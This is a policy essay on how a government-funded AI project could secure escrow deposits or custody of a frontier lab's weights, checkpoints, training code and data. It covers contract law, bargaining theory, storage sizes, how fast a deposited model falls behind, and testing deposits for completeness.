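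Officials also need to know what to order when they use these tools. The Inspector General's 2025 audit covered four Air Force programmes, chosen from 63 without statistical sampling. Only one could show how it had worked out and validated its data needs, though three of the four did include the rights they had planned for in their contracts. If the Air Force struggles to document what it needs for a helicopter, a new AI agency could easily order only the weights when it needed a full checkpoint.

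### The Pentagon's 2025 guidance on AI

In August 2025, the Pentagon applied these lessons to AI in a 15-page supplement to its guidebook, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. Trope, a lawyer who advises on defence contracts, quotes and analyses much of it. The supplement's list of possible programme objectives begins with "Sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock". Others include retraining or tuning models on new data, letting partners outside government modify a system, and moving it to other platforms.

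The supplement advises programmes that will retrain or transfer models to plan how they will secure rights to the training data, the weights and the supporting documentation. It groups weights with other parameters as "model data" and notes that they determine whether someone can maintain a model, retrain it and change its behaviour. This is close to the case for custody, because it assumes the government may need to work on the weights. A public project that borrows this language should add the training code and a full checkpoint.

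The supplement advises officials on planning and gives the government no rights beyond those in a contract. It mentions retraining nine times, but the passages Trope examines don't specify who would do it, a gap Trope considers central. The phrase "if the program will retrain models" could refer to retraining by the original lab, government staff or a competitor. A lab might readily agree to retrain its own model for the government but refuse to let a rival do it, or charge far more for permission.

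Trope is also concerned about the purpose of the retraining. Further training could turn a model bought for aerial reconnaissance into part of a weapon, a change a lab may want its contract to forbid. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 made it harder to leave such limits vague. For a public project, the contract should specify who may retrain the model, for which purposes, and whether the lab has any say after it delivers the copy. Without those terms, a government that has the weights, the machines and a willing successor could still spend its first months arguing about whether the work is allowed.

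### Models on government machines

Some public bodies already have models on their own computers. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at three US nuclear-weapons laboratories. This shows that a leading lab may be willing to let its weights run on a government site. Such an installation would give a public project only the first level of use. The project would need further terms to fine-tune the model or give it to another developer, and further deliveries to continue its training.

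South Korea has tried a different approach, a contest in which the state supports several teams and eliminates some at each stage. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt, and dropped two of them in January 2026. Like a dismissed contractor lab, an eliminated team has expertise and half-finished work that the state may still want. Paying for a team's chips wouldn't necessarily entitle a government to the team's checkpoints and code, so a government running such a contest should make their delivery a condition of entry, while every team still wants to get in.

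The Swiss institutions behind Apertus avoided the problem by building the model themselves. A government that hires a private lab has to negotiate for a working copy, protect it from theft and have staff who use it. A small team that runs each new checkpoint, fine-tunes it and occasionally resumes training for a few hours would find out which files were missing while the lab was still under contract to supply them.

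## The case against relying on deposits

Supporters of escrow and of government custody both assume that a copy of the model would help the project if it fell out with its lab. Sceptics doubt this, and lawyers made the same argument about ordinary software long before labs had weights to deposit. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, asked whether the practice was "an exercise in futility" and argued that customers may not need it because programs have short lives, escrow agents rarely release anything, and customers can increasingly turn to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Mezrich also found the agents' terms deficient on confidentiality, liability and indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses).

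A company that will replace a program in four years gains from escrow only if the supplier fails before then, and most suppliers won't. If the supplier does fail and the company could move to an open-source program, a release would save it only the trouble of moving. For that small gain, someone has to pay fees every year, and the supplier has to leave its secrets with an agent that accepts little liability for losing them.

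Shawn Helms and Alfred Cheng suspect in *Source Code Escrow* (Law360, 2008) that customers ask for escrow out of habit and because others do. A public project's lawyers could do the same, since they would probably start from a software template that already has an escrow clause. The project's directors might then mistake that clause for a plan to replace the lab.

Pillion, in *Contract Corner*, a note for clients of the law firm Morgan Lewis, tells customers to ask whether they would want to use the source code, and whether they could, before negotiating for it. They may decide against escrow if they lack the staff to host and maintain the software, or if they could switch to another product. A project that leaves all the technical work to its lab lacks that staff from the start.

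In a 2017 exchange among members of the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers, one supplier's lawyer wrote that customers would need "half of our staff" to make the company's hosted software work. Another objected that a fixed copy can't capture a service that changes continually and depends on outside tools the supplier has no right to deposit. Both worked for companies that would rather deposit nothing, so they had reason to emphasize the difficulties. Jeremy Liles, whose company sold a service Liles called extremely complex, disagreed. The company offered escrow and, for a fee, its engineers took clients through the whole process of setting up the system from the deposit in a new environment.

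### Four things that all have to happen

Sceptics argue that a deposit can fail at any of four steps. An event listed in the contract must first occur, and then the release must be prompt, the files complete and the successor capable.

Each step can fail. Pillion notes that suppliers try to limit release to cases where they go bankrupt or out of business. Under the standard procedure in Moore & Van Allen's *Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a developer can dispute the release, and the customer may then wait months or even years for a decision. The lab may also have left something out of the deposit, and its engineers may never have written down some of what a successor needs to know.

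The percentages below are invented.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A listed event occurs during the contract | 10% | 10% |
| The agent releases the deposit in time | 60% | 6% |
| The deposit is complete and current | 60% | 3.6% |
| A successor can use it | 60% | 2.2% |

The chance of rescue is only 2% mainly because the event itself is unlikely (the first row), and that is no more an argument against deposits than a low chance of fire is an argument against fire insurance. The sceptics have a stronger argument in the cases where the event does occur, because the deposit then works only about 22% of the time and the project has paid for insurance that usually fails when it is needed.

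Even a small chance of rescue could be worth buying if the potential loss is large enough. Five years of escrow for one ordinary program cost about $12,700 at the prices in the Pentagon's template. With a 2.2% chance of rescue, the customer breaks even if a rescue would save it roughly $590,000. If escrow for a frontier model cost $20 million, again an invented figure, a rescue would have to save the project about $930 million to break even.

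Multiplying the percentages also treats the steps as independent, which hides the difference between a lab that collapses and a solvent lab that disputes the release. Suppose half of all release events are collapses, in which each of the last three steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, and half are disputes, in which each has a 30% chance. The average for each step is still 60%, but the deposit now works in 73% of collapses and under 3% of disputes, or 38% of cases overall. The original estimate of 22% was therefore too low overall, even though it greatly overstated the chance of success in a dispute.

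Bankruptcy law could undermine the more hopeful half of that calculation. Štorha (2020) concludes in *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution* that escrow doesn't seem to be a viable protection when the developer goes bankrupt, which is the event most customers have in mind. Under standard terms, the developer still controls the deposited material, so a bankruptcy can freeze the customer's claim, invalidate a clause that makes bankruptcy the trigger for release, and allow the trustee to sell the software to someone else. If those obstacles cut the chance of release in a collapse from 90% to 30%, the deposit would work in only 24% of collapses. Careful drafting helps somewhat. Pillion recommends granting the licence when the contract is signed, but allowing its use only after a release, because US bankruptcy law protects existing licences.

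Defenders of escrow blame bad contracts for many of these failures. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), an article for technology lawyers, says that customers often treat escrow as an afterthought and accept the supplier's standard form. It recommends regular testing, a narrow right for the supplier to challenge a release, and a longer list of release conditions, such as a change of control, the loss of key engineers or a cash balance below a set level. A public project could ask for all of these terms, and they would improve its odds of getting a usable deposit, but it would still have to find a successor able to work with the deposit.

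### Which objections apply to AI

Mezrich's point that software has a short useful life applies even more strongly to AI. Frontier labs often replace their models within a year, so a year-long dispute could end with the release of an obsolete model from escrow. The weights lose their value fastest, while training code and a data pipeline probably last longer because a lab is likely to reuse much of both for its next model. A successor to the lab could do the same.

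The escrow agents' weak terms also matter more when the deposit is a frontier model. A storage company could not compensate a lab for the theft of one, even if its contract required it to.

The rarity of releases is a weaker objection to relying on deposits for AI than for office software, because a customer that loses an accounting package can buy another, while a public project may have spent most of its budget on its only model. The record of ordinary software suppliers is also weak evidence of how often a handful of frontier labs will fail or fall out with governments.

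Open alternatives can make a deposit unnecessary if a published model can do the job, and Mezrich's argument then applies almost unchanged. But if the project paid for abilities that no published model has, it is in the position SCL warns about, where a customer may have to develop a replacement from scratch.

### Doing without a deposit

Sceptics can point out that the project could instead spend the money on keeping two suppliers running, building on an open-weight model, or employing its own developers.

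With two suppliers, the project can leave one without anyone's permission. *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) contrasts this with source-code escrow, which protects a customer whose supplier fails. A customer that can switch is also protected when the supplier is healthy but the deal has become a bad one.

Brandes warns buyers against relying on the word "compatible", as in services sold as "OpenAI compatible". A shared request format lets a project redirect its queries with little work, but the second model may answer them differently. Brandes proposes five tests, which come down to whether:

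- the shared interface covers what the work depends on
- someone other than the supplier can check that it does
- the standard is outside the supplier's sole control
- the customer can move its data, settings and procedures
- the customer has identified and isolated any features peculiar to one supplier

A buyer can roughly check the first by listing the twenty behaviours its work relies on most and counting how many the standard covers.

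The project would pay for two contracts, two security reviews, and staff to keep its prompts and tests working on both models. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, give an idea of the scale of spending. If the project had both labs develop a model to its specification, the cost might nearly double. Even then, neither lab could continue developing the other's model, and both might refuse the same military or police use.

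An open-weight model costs less to obtain, and the project can hire anyone to adapt it. *Half a Century of Public Software Institutions*, an economics paper on open source, argues that users invest too little in a product when the return depends on the vendor's future cooperation and no contract can secure that cooperation in advance. Open weights are appealing partly because a project with its own copy depends much less on the vendor. The project still has to pay for GPUs, engineers and fine-tuning.

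But the publisher can stop releasing new versions, and most publishers provide only enough to run and adapt the current one. Rival governments can download the same model. The project may also become dependent on the company that maintains its version. *Soft-lockins in Public Sector Acquisitions of Open Source Software-solutions* (2024) examines a municipal e-service platform whose source code was in a repository that one of the municipalities owned and managed. The main supplier checked the code's quality in-house and didn't share the results, which made it harder for others to trust the software or contribute to it. The study recommends writing such checks into the contract. A project that hires a lab to fine-tune an open-weight model should likewise require the lab's test results.

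A public team is the most expensive choice. A government that wanted to compete with frontier labs would need training runs far larger than Olmo 3's, which cost $2.75 million, as well as years of research and salaries high enough to keep its staff from joining those labs. It might still end up with a weaker model. But a public team is the only alternative that also makes a deposit more useful, because its engineers could work with the files, so the sceptics' case is weakest against a project that has both a team and a deposit.

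### The deposit as a threat

Defenders of escrow can also reply that a deposit may improve the lab's behaviour even if the agent never releases it. Raymond, a former contracts specialist at an escrow company, reports in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* that customers often see escrow as leverage over a developer whose support disappoints them, and that developers worry customers will use the threat of release this way. If both are right, the deposit is useful even in years when nothing goes wrong.

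Bargaining theory offers a way to test this. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) studied how a bargainer's best alternative affects a deal. Their model predicts that the alternative makes no difference unless the bargainer would take it. The prediction did well in their experiment against the conventional approach, which treats each side's alternative as the starting point for dividing the gains.

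Suppose another year with the lab is worth $500 million to the project and costs the lab $200 million. If both sides are equally patient, they might split the $300 million gain by agreeing on a price of $350 million, which would leave the project $150 million ahead. If a successor took over successfully using the deposit, the project would be $250 million ahead after paying the successor. If the takeover failed, the project would be left with nothing.

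If the takeover were certain to work, the lab would have to cut its price to $250 million to keep the contract. With a 22% chance of success, the takeover is worth about $54 million to the project. That is less than the $150 million it already gets, so the lab can ignore the threat and the price stays at $350 million. The deposit affects the price only once the chance of success passes 60%. Real negotiations may be less predictable. Abreu and Manea show in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* that a related game with one seller and two buyers can produce a wide range of prices, as well as costly delays.

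The example also assumes that the project can obtain the deposit. If the lab has met all its obligations but asks for more money at renewal, no ordinary release condition has occurred, and the deposit gives the project no leverage over the price.

The threat of release is more convincing when the lab has broken its contract. The lab may then worry less about a successor succeeding than about a rival reading its training code, so even a deposit too incomplete to continue the model could frighten it. The threat works best if the project can demand a release without ending the contract. Under the Pentagon's sample terms, the customer has to end the contract first, which gives it a reason not to carry out the threat. A lab that fears exposure also has an incentive to deposit as little as it can.

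Custody gives a project a stronger bargaining position. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) distinguishes what a bargainer can get by leaving the talks from the benefits it has while they continue. A house seller, for instance, can keep living in the house during negotiations. Muthoo also explains that the more patient side gets the better deal. A government that can lawfully run its own copy during a dispute benefits while talks continue and can be more patient.

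Qt, a toolkit for building graphical interfaces, shows how a standing threat of release can influence an owner. In 1998, Qt's owner and KDE, a free-software community that relies on Qt, created a foundation to keep it free. If the owner stops publishing a free edition, the foundation can release Qt under a permissive licence. According to KDE, each side appoints two board members, KDE's representatives decide ties, and the agreements survive a takeover, merger or bankruptcy. Qt has changed owners several times since 1998. Schumacher (2020), in *The KDE Free Qt Foundation*, credits the agreement with bringing KDE into negotiations whenever Qt's owners decided on licence changes. After 25 years, KDE (2023) still described release as a right to use "if necessary".

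The threat had limits. The agreement let the owner wait up to 12 months before publishing each version on free terms. In April 2020, Schmidt-Wischhöfer reported in *Qt, Open Source and corona* (2020) that the owner was considering reserving every release for paying customers for the full 12 months, because the pandemic had increased the pressure for short-term revenue. It would reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere. The foundation couldn't prevent such a delay because the contract allowed it, though it could still guarantee that the code would eventually be free.

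Five months later, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), in *Annual Report about the KDE Free Qt Foundation*, wrote that KDE's representatives had resisted pressure to accept far-reaching changes at short notice. The company had accepted some of the changes that KDE's representatives wanted to its paid licences, but talks on the main agreement had stalled. KDE e.V. (2025), the association that represents the community, was still collecting ideas for a new agreement in 2025. Qt's users could at least keep working with the previous version during a 12-month delay. If a public project's lab could lawfully withhold each new AI model for a year, the project could only threaten to release a model that was already out of date.

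## What a frontier lab would have to hand over, and how often

A deposit can rescue a project, or give a lab reason to worry, only if it contains what a successor would need. US law already defines a complete set of software, in section 871 of the 2018 defence authorization act, now section 4576 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Department of Defense officials negotiating for noncommercial software must consider acquiring everything needed to rebuild it from its source code and libraries (the ready-made code it draws on), test it, and install a working copy on the relevant hardware.

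Under the statute, the software should also arrive in a usable digital format and should not rely on outside code or data unless the contractor delivers those too. If the agreed terms rule that out, the contractor should supply enough documentation for others to maintain the software and understand its interfaces and revision history. The duty is weak because officials only have to consider buying the full set and may then buy less.

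The department's regulation *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* adds a fourth purpose, to sustain and support the software over its life cycle. It also makes an exception that allows delivered software to rely on an outside product if that product is commercially available with the licence rights the government needs.

Most of this would not bind a lab that sells its model as a commercial product. For commercial software, the regulation forbids officials from demanding technical information that the vendor doesn't normally give the public, except about changes made at government expense. A lab that fine-tuned its commercial model for a government might have to document only the fine-tuning. The two sides can agree to more, so a public project could copy the statute's definition into its contract, but it would have to extend the definition first.

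### Where a trained model doesn't fit the definition

Engineers can usually rebuild ordinary software from its source code in minutes or hours, and the result behaves like the original. Rebuilding a frontier model means repeating the whole training run, which can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, the new weights would probably differ from the old ones, because tiny differences in the order of the arithmetic add up across thousands of chips. The statute treats the source code as the original and the working program as a by-product, but a model's weights, which correspond to the working program, are the most expensive part of the deposit.

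The statute also has no equivalent of resuming a training run, because partly compiled software has no comparable use. It mentions data only as something the software might rely on. A lawyer could argue that training data are "related materials" necessary to reproduce a model, but the standard defence rules offer little support. Bowne and Holte, in *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, written for the US Air Force's legal service, conclude that those rules give the government no rights to datasets, or to their format or quality. They cite a case in which the Court of Federal Claims held that a contractor's vendor lists were not technical data. The Pentagon's 2025 supplement on AI, which Trope analyses, does name weights and training data, but only as advice.

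Bowne and Holte recommend negotiating special terms. One of their sample clauses, which would suit a public project well, requires the contractor to keep all data generated under the contract for three years after the work ends, or until the government asks for them. A training run produces a lot of intermediate material that a lab might otherwise delete, and keeping it costs much less than packaging it for someone else.

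### The inventory

The table lists what a complete deposit would contain, the lowest level of use that requires each group of items, and a reasonable schedule for updates.

| Material | Lowest level of use | When the lab should update it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, serving code | Run | With each version the project receives |
| Tests, safety classifiers, known faults | Run | With each version, and when the lab finds a serious fault |
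| Fine-tuning code and data, reward models, training environments | Adapt | With each version |
| Full checkpoint, including optimizer state | Continue | Monthly during training, and at the end of each stage |
| Training code, run logs, cluster configuration, chip-specific code | Continue | Daily |
| Prepared training data and mixing rules | Continue | Whenever the mix changes |
| Raw data and filters | Rebuild | Whenever the lab adds a source or changes a filter |

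The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the numbers would stand for the wrong tokens and the model would produce nonsense. The serving code spreads the weights across several GPUs, marks where a user's message begins and ends, and turns the model's output back into text.

Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and replies for dangerous material. A successor with the weights but without the classifiers could run a service that seemed identical to most users and had much weaker protection against misuse. The lab should also hand over its tests and its list of known faults, including prompts that have defeated its safeguards. That list would be valuable to an attacker, so whoever holds it has to guard it as closely as the weights.

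Anyone with the weights and some examples can fine-tune a model, but fine-tuning it as the lab did also requires the lab's reward models and training environments. A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, and the training program reinforces the answers that score well. A training environment is a simulated task with a way of checking success, such as a faulty program and the tests it should pass once the model has repaired it. Without these, a successor would have to guess what the lab had rewarded, and its own training might weaken behaviour that the project valued.

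A full checkpoint also depends on the cluster that produced it. Its size depends partly on how the developer splits the model across chips, as Mazzie (2026) notes in *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*. A successor whose cluster is smaller or arranged differently may therefore have to convert the checkpoint before loading it, and needs the original cluster's configuration to do so.

Run logs record errors, crashes and the engineers' interventions, such as skipping a batch of corrupted data or reducing the size of each adjustment to the weights after training became unstable. A successor without the logs could repeat the same costly mistakes. If the lab trains on Google's chips and the successor owns Nvidia's, the successor will also have to rewrite and retune the chip-specific code before it can train efficiently.

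A successor could use the prepared training data to repeat the lab's training, but it would need the raw data and filters to make different choices about what to include. For example, if the lab's filters removed most medical text and the project later wanted a model for hospitals, the successor would need the raw data to recover that text and the filters to know why it was missing.

### Storage

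The main files for a model with a trillion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, total 134 terabytes. The full checkpoint already includes the weights.

| Material | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |
| Full checkpoint | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 terabytes |
| Prepared training text | 30 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 120 terabytes |

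The figure of 14 bytes per weight comes from the common set-up that Han and colleagues describe, and other estimates are close to it. Lockwood's *storage for LLM training* suggests 16 bytes per weight as a rule of thumb. The industry group MLCommons runs a storage benchmark that includes model sizes that imitate Meta's Llama 3 family. Slides from OpenSFS (2026), an association for supercomputer file systems, give the benchmark's checkpoint for 405 billion weights as 5.29 terabytes, or about 13 bytes per weight.

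The same slides give 18 terabytes for a model labelled "1T". The label may be rounded, since StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* lists the largest model in the 2026 benchmark at 1.25 trillion weights. If that is the same model, its checkpoint takes 14.4 bytes per weight. A project that set aside 20 terabytes per checkpoint would have more than enough space under any of these estimates.

File size is a weak excuse for an incomplete deposit. Five 30-terabyte hard disks could hold all 134 terabytes. The checkpoint would take about three hours to send at a steady 10 gigabits per second, and the training text about 27. Raw data take up more room, particularly if they include video, and a year of monthly checkpoints would need 168 terabytes. But even if the raw data were ten times the size of the prepared text, they would come to 1.2 petabytes, an ordinary amount for a data centre.

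### Material that belongs to someone else

A lab has less freedom over material that it doesn't own or can't lawfully share. A publisher may have licensed its archive to that lab alone and barred further copies. Records of users' conversations contain personal data, and if a user has a legal right to have them deleted, someone has to delete the deposited copy too. Some steps in the data pipeline may call another company's cloud service, so the lab has no program to deposit for those steps. The training code is likely to depend on libraries from chip makers and other firms. The list could be long, since one openly documented Olmo 3 model has 409 upstream artifacts.

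Carteret County, North Carolina, lost more than 4,400 electronic ballots in the November 2004 election, and the state legislature passed a strict law on voting machines the following August. The current text, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Voting systems*, requires vendors to place in escrow "all software that is relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation". The deposit must include source code, build scripts, documentation and a list of the programmers responsible. A wilful violation is a felony, and the state can add a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation.

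About 20 of the state's counties already used voting machines from Diebold Election Systems. The company asked the State Board of Elections what to do about software that belonged to other companies. The board told vendors to deposit all "available" software and explain why the rest was unavailable. But the word "available" wasn't in the statute, and Diebold feared prosecution if it followed the board's advice. It sued on 4 November 2005, asking a court to settle the question.

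In the transcript of the Wake County Superior Court's *Motions Hearing* (2005), Diebold's lawyer said that the company's own code was already in escrow, with North Carolina as the beneficiary. Diebold had difficulty with other companies' products, such as Microsoft Windows. It didn't have the source code for some of them, its licences might forbid it to share others, and it could not name every programmer who had worked on Windows. When the lawyer warned that perhaps none of the vendors could comply, Judge Narley Cashwell replied, "that ain't my problem." Cashwell dismissed the case on 28 November because no dispute existed yet.

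The board certified Diebold three days later anyway, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers had opposed the company in court. Diebold still faced an escrow deadline of 22 December, and it withdrew the day before. Robertson (2005), in *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*, reports that another approved vendor, Sequoia, had pulled out earlier that month. That left Election Systems & Software, which said it would comply with all the requirements, though Diebold's lawyer didn't believe any vendor could.

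Third-party code may not have been Diebold's only reason for leaving. *Diebold Crisis*, a chronology by campaigners who opposed the company, says that Diebold had escrowed Microsoft software in Georgia, "or claimed to". If it had, the criminal penalties may have mattered more than the licences. Either way, a broad duty with severe penalties left the state with only one supplier.

North Carolina also had a harder problem than a public project would. EFF explains that the law let election officials and party chairs examine the code for security flaws, so the state could not have solved the problem by buying its own copy of Windows. A project that only wants to keep its model running can often buy the missing product, and the exception in the Pentagon's regulation would allow that.

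The phrase "all software" demands the impossible, while "all available software" lets the lab decide what is available. A contract could instead require the lab to deposit everything it has the right to deposit and to list everything else by name, version, owner and licence, with a substitute where one exists. Other terms could deal with particular gaps:

- When the lab buys new data for the project, it could negotiate a licence that also covers a successor.
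- When it uses a cloud service, it could deposit its settings and the results it has already received.
- When it can't share personal data, it could deposit the filters and a detailed description, so that a successor could collect something similar.

The last of these would be a poor substitute for the data, and a model trained on that data might be impossible to rebuild exactly.

### How fast a deposit ages

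*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, offers a way to estimate how quickly a deposited model falls behind. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimates that the time horizon of the newest models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, after *t* months their time horizon would be longer than a deposited model's by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6.

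| Age of the deposit | How far ahead the newest models are |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |
| 15 months | 18 times |

If the lab updates the deposit every quarter and then disputes its release for a year, the project will receive a model between 12 and 15 months old. Daily updates would reduce that to 12 months, but the newest models would still be ahead by a factor of ten. Frequent updates are most useful when release is quick or the government already holds the copy.

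These factors are only a proxy for lost value. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and usefulness does not rise in proportion to the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

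The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change either way would put the one-year growth factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

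More seriously, the trend may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside two labs. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If Naam is right, a deposit loses practical value more slowly than the table suggests.

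A deposited model does not get worse at what it already does. A tax agency that uses its model to sort letters may not care that newer models can work alone for a day, but a defence ministry probably will if its rivals have them.

### Periodic deposits and continuous mirrors

With periodic deposits, the lab's staff choose a finished version, describe it and send it, so everyone knows what the package should contain and testers have a stable version to work on. But a lab can skip an update when relations worsen, and under a quarterly schedule the project might not notice for three months. VITA advises agencies to make sure they can check that the escrow agent has every current version, but that check can only be as frequent as the deposits.

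A continuous mirror automatically copies new checkpoints and changes to the lab's code repositories. The volume is manageable if the mirror copies only some checkpoints. Copying one full checkpoint a day would need an average of 1.3 gigabits per second. Copying one every hour would need 31 gigabits per second and fill 336 terabytes of storage a day. The extra copies would have little benefit, because labs save that often mainly to recover from crashes.

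The bottleneck is sending checkpoints over the network connection out of the building, not saving them. Lockwood (2025), using records of more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training jobs, found that even models with a trillion weights need storage speeds of only a few hundred gigabytes per second. At 300 gigabytes per second, a cluster would save 14 terabytes in 47 seconds.

A mirror of a lab's repositories copies broken code and half-finished experiments, and perhaps passwords left in scripts. If it also copied deletions, the lab could erase the deposit by deleting its own files, so the holder has to keep old versions where the lab can't erase them. The lab would also worry about exposing research it was doing for other customers, and a permanent connection to its network would give thieves another way in.

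Code, settings and logs are small and change every day, so a mirror limited to the project's own repositories suits them. Checkpoints are large and matter mostly at certain points in a run, so the lab can send them monthly and at the end of each stage. Whenever the project receives a new version of the model, the lab should also deposit a complete, labelled set of the matching files.

North Carolina's law also requires the vendor to report any change to the escrowed items. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the items match what the state's machines are using and ensure that they continue to match. A public project could ask a lab's chief executive for the same statement, with financial penalties instead of felony charges.

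### Models that the lab keeps for itself

Labs also use models that they don't sell, and may now rely on them to build new models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. A successor that received all of a lab's code but none of its internal models might therefore develop the project's model much more slowly than the lab would have.

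The deposit should include any internal model that writes training examples, filters data or scores answers, because the pipeline can't run without it and the statute prohibits relying on undelivered code or data. If the lab can't hand over such a model, it should at least deposit the examples and scores the model produced. A successor could then repeat the existing training but not extend it in the same way. A model that only helps engineers write code doesn't need to be deposited, because the successor can use a commercial assistant instead, though perhaps a weaker one.

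The hardest case is a new model that the lab has finished but uses only internally. A clause requiring the "latest version" might not cover it, and the two sides would discover their disagreement only when the project needed the model. The contract could define the latest version as the newest model the lab has supplied to the project, plus every other model that its training pipeline uses. If the project paid to train the internal model, it has a good argument for including that model too.

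Labs would probably resist any wider definition. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company that guards descriptions of its internal research so closely is unlikely to deposit the models that do the research unless it has a very good reason.

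## Checking that the deposited material is complete and works

A lab can deposit something useless even if the contract lists every file a successor would need. It might send an old version, forget a dataset, or encrypt the files and leave out the key. The problem may go unnoticed for years, because nobody uses an escrow deposit until something has gone wrong. Escrow agents therefore sell tests to find gaps while the supplier can still fill them.

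### How escrow agents test software

The escrow firm EscrowTech says in *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* that its technicians check every deposit at no extra charge and that customers can pay for further checks. The free check makes sure that the files open, that no missing password locks them and that they contain no viruses.

| Test | Price | What the tester does | What it can miss |
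|---|---|---|---|
| File listing | $295, or $595 a year | Lists each file's name, size, type and fingerprint | Whether these are the right files |
| Deposit analysis | $1,095 | Reviews the documentation, source code and outside components | Whether the code compiles |
| Build | From $2,995 | Turns the source code into a program, following the supplier's instructions | Whether it is the program the customer uses |
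| Binary comparison | Not listed | Builds the program and compares it with the customer's live copy | Whether it will run on new machines |
| Test plan | On request | Sets up a working system and runs the customer's own tests | Faults those tests don't cover |

A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file's contents. If the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. EscrowTech's listing uses two old methods, MD5 and SHA-1, and researchers have created different files that share a hash with each method. This weakness hardly matters for detecting accidental damage, but a public project that needs to detect deliberate substitution should ask for a newer method such as SHA-256.

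Building the software is the easiest way to test whether the deposited files work together, but an incomplete deposit can still pass. In *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, Weigl, Binder and colleagues tested aTunes, an open-source music player with about 82,000 lines of code, as though a supplier had deposited it. The source code compiled, and the result matched the released program once they used the right compiler version and ignored details such as the time of the build.

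Even so, they found no description of the program's overall design, which would slow down a new developer. They couldn't identify five of the nine ready-made libraries in the deposit, and a supplier could use such a library to hide code it didn't want to share. Their tool also flagged 71 files that seemed to call outside web services, which can't be deposited. This did little harm for a music player, since the unknown libraries only helped with installation and the web services supplied optional extras. It could matter far more for a frontier lab whose data pipeline calls cloud services.

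### How often deposits fail

The best-known failure figures come from Iron Mountain, the storage company that was the escrow agent in the Louisiana agreement. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) states that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed more input from programmers. Both figures come from the company's own statistics, not from the survey in the title, which asked 174 business and technology leaders about their use of escrow.

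Iron Mountain's undated *Enterprise escrow best practices report* gives a different figure: over 76% of the deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete and could not be compiled without the developer's help. Neither document defines "incomplete" or gives the number of deposits tested.

Iron Mountain sold the tests, so it had an interest in high failure rates. The deposits it analysed may also be unrepresentative. Customers probably pay to test the programs they worry about most, which would raise the failure rate, but suppliers who expect a test may prepare more carefully, which would lower it. And a deposit that lacks one file counts as incomplete even if the supplier could quickly send it. The figures are good evidence that testers often find something missing, but we can't infer much from them about how many deposits would be useless after a release.

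If the two 2009 percentages describe the same deposits, at least 26% of them contained everything on the list and still needed a programmer's help. This is a bigger concern for a public project than the missing files, because a longer inventory wouldn't fix it.

These rates would make a large difference to the sceptics' calculation. Their example assumed a 60% chance that a deposit was complete, and the deposit worked after about 22% of release events. If only 34% of deposits were complete, as Iron Mountain's 2009 figure implies, a deposit would work after 12% of release events. If testing and repairs raised the share to 95%, it would work after 34%. Few other escrow terms could improve the odds as much for the few thousand dollars it costs to test ordinary software, though testing an AI model costs far more.

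### Building the same program twice

Comparing a rebuilt program with the live one is useful only if the same source code produces the same program each time. Often it doesn't, because build tools write the current time into their output, process files in whatever order the disk returns them, and insert random numbers. Engineers call a build reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical result.

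*An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems*, by Shi, Wen and colleagues, describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company where most of them worked, tackled this problem. They report in their summary that the share of verified build outputs rose from less than 50% to 100%, but only one of the three systems started below 50%. In that system, 32% of the output files matched at first on one platform and none on another. The other two systems started at 83% and 88%.

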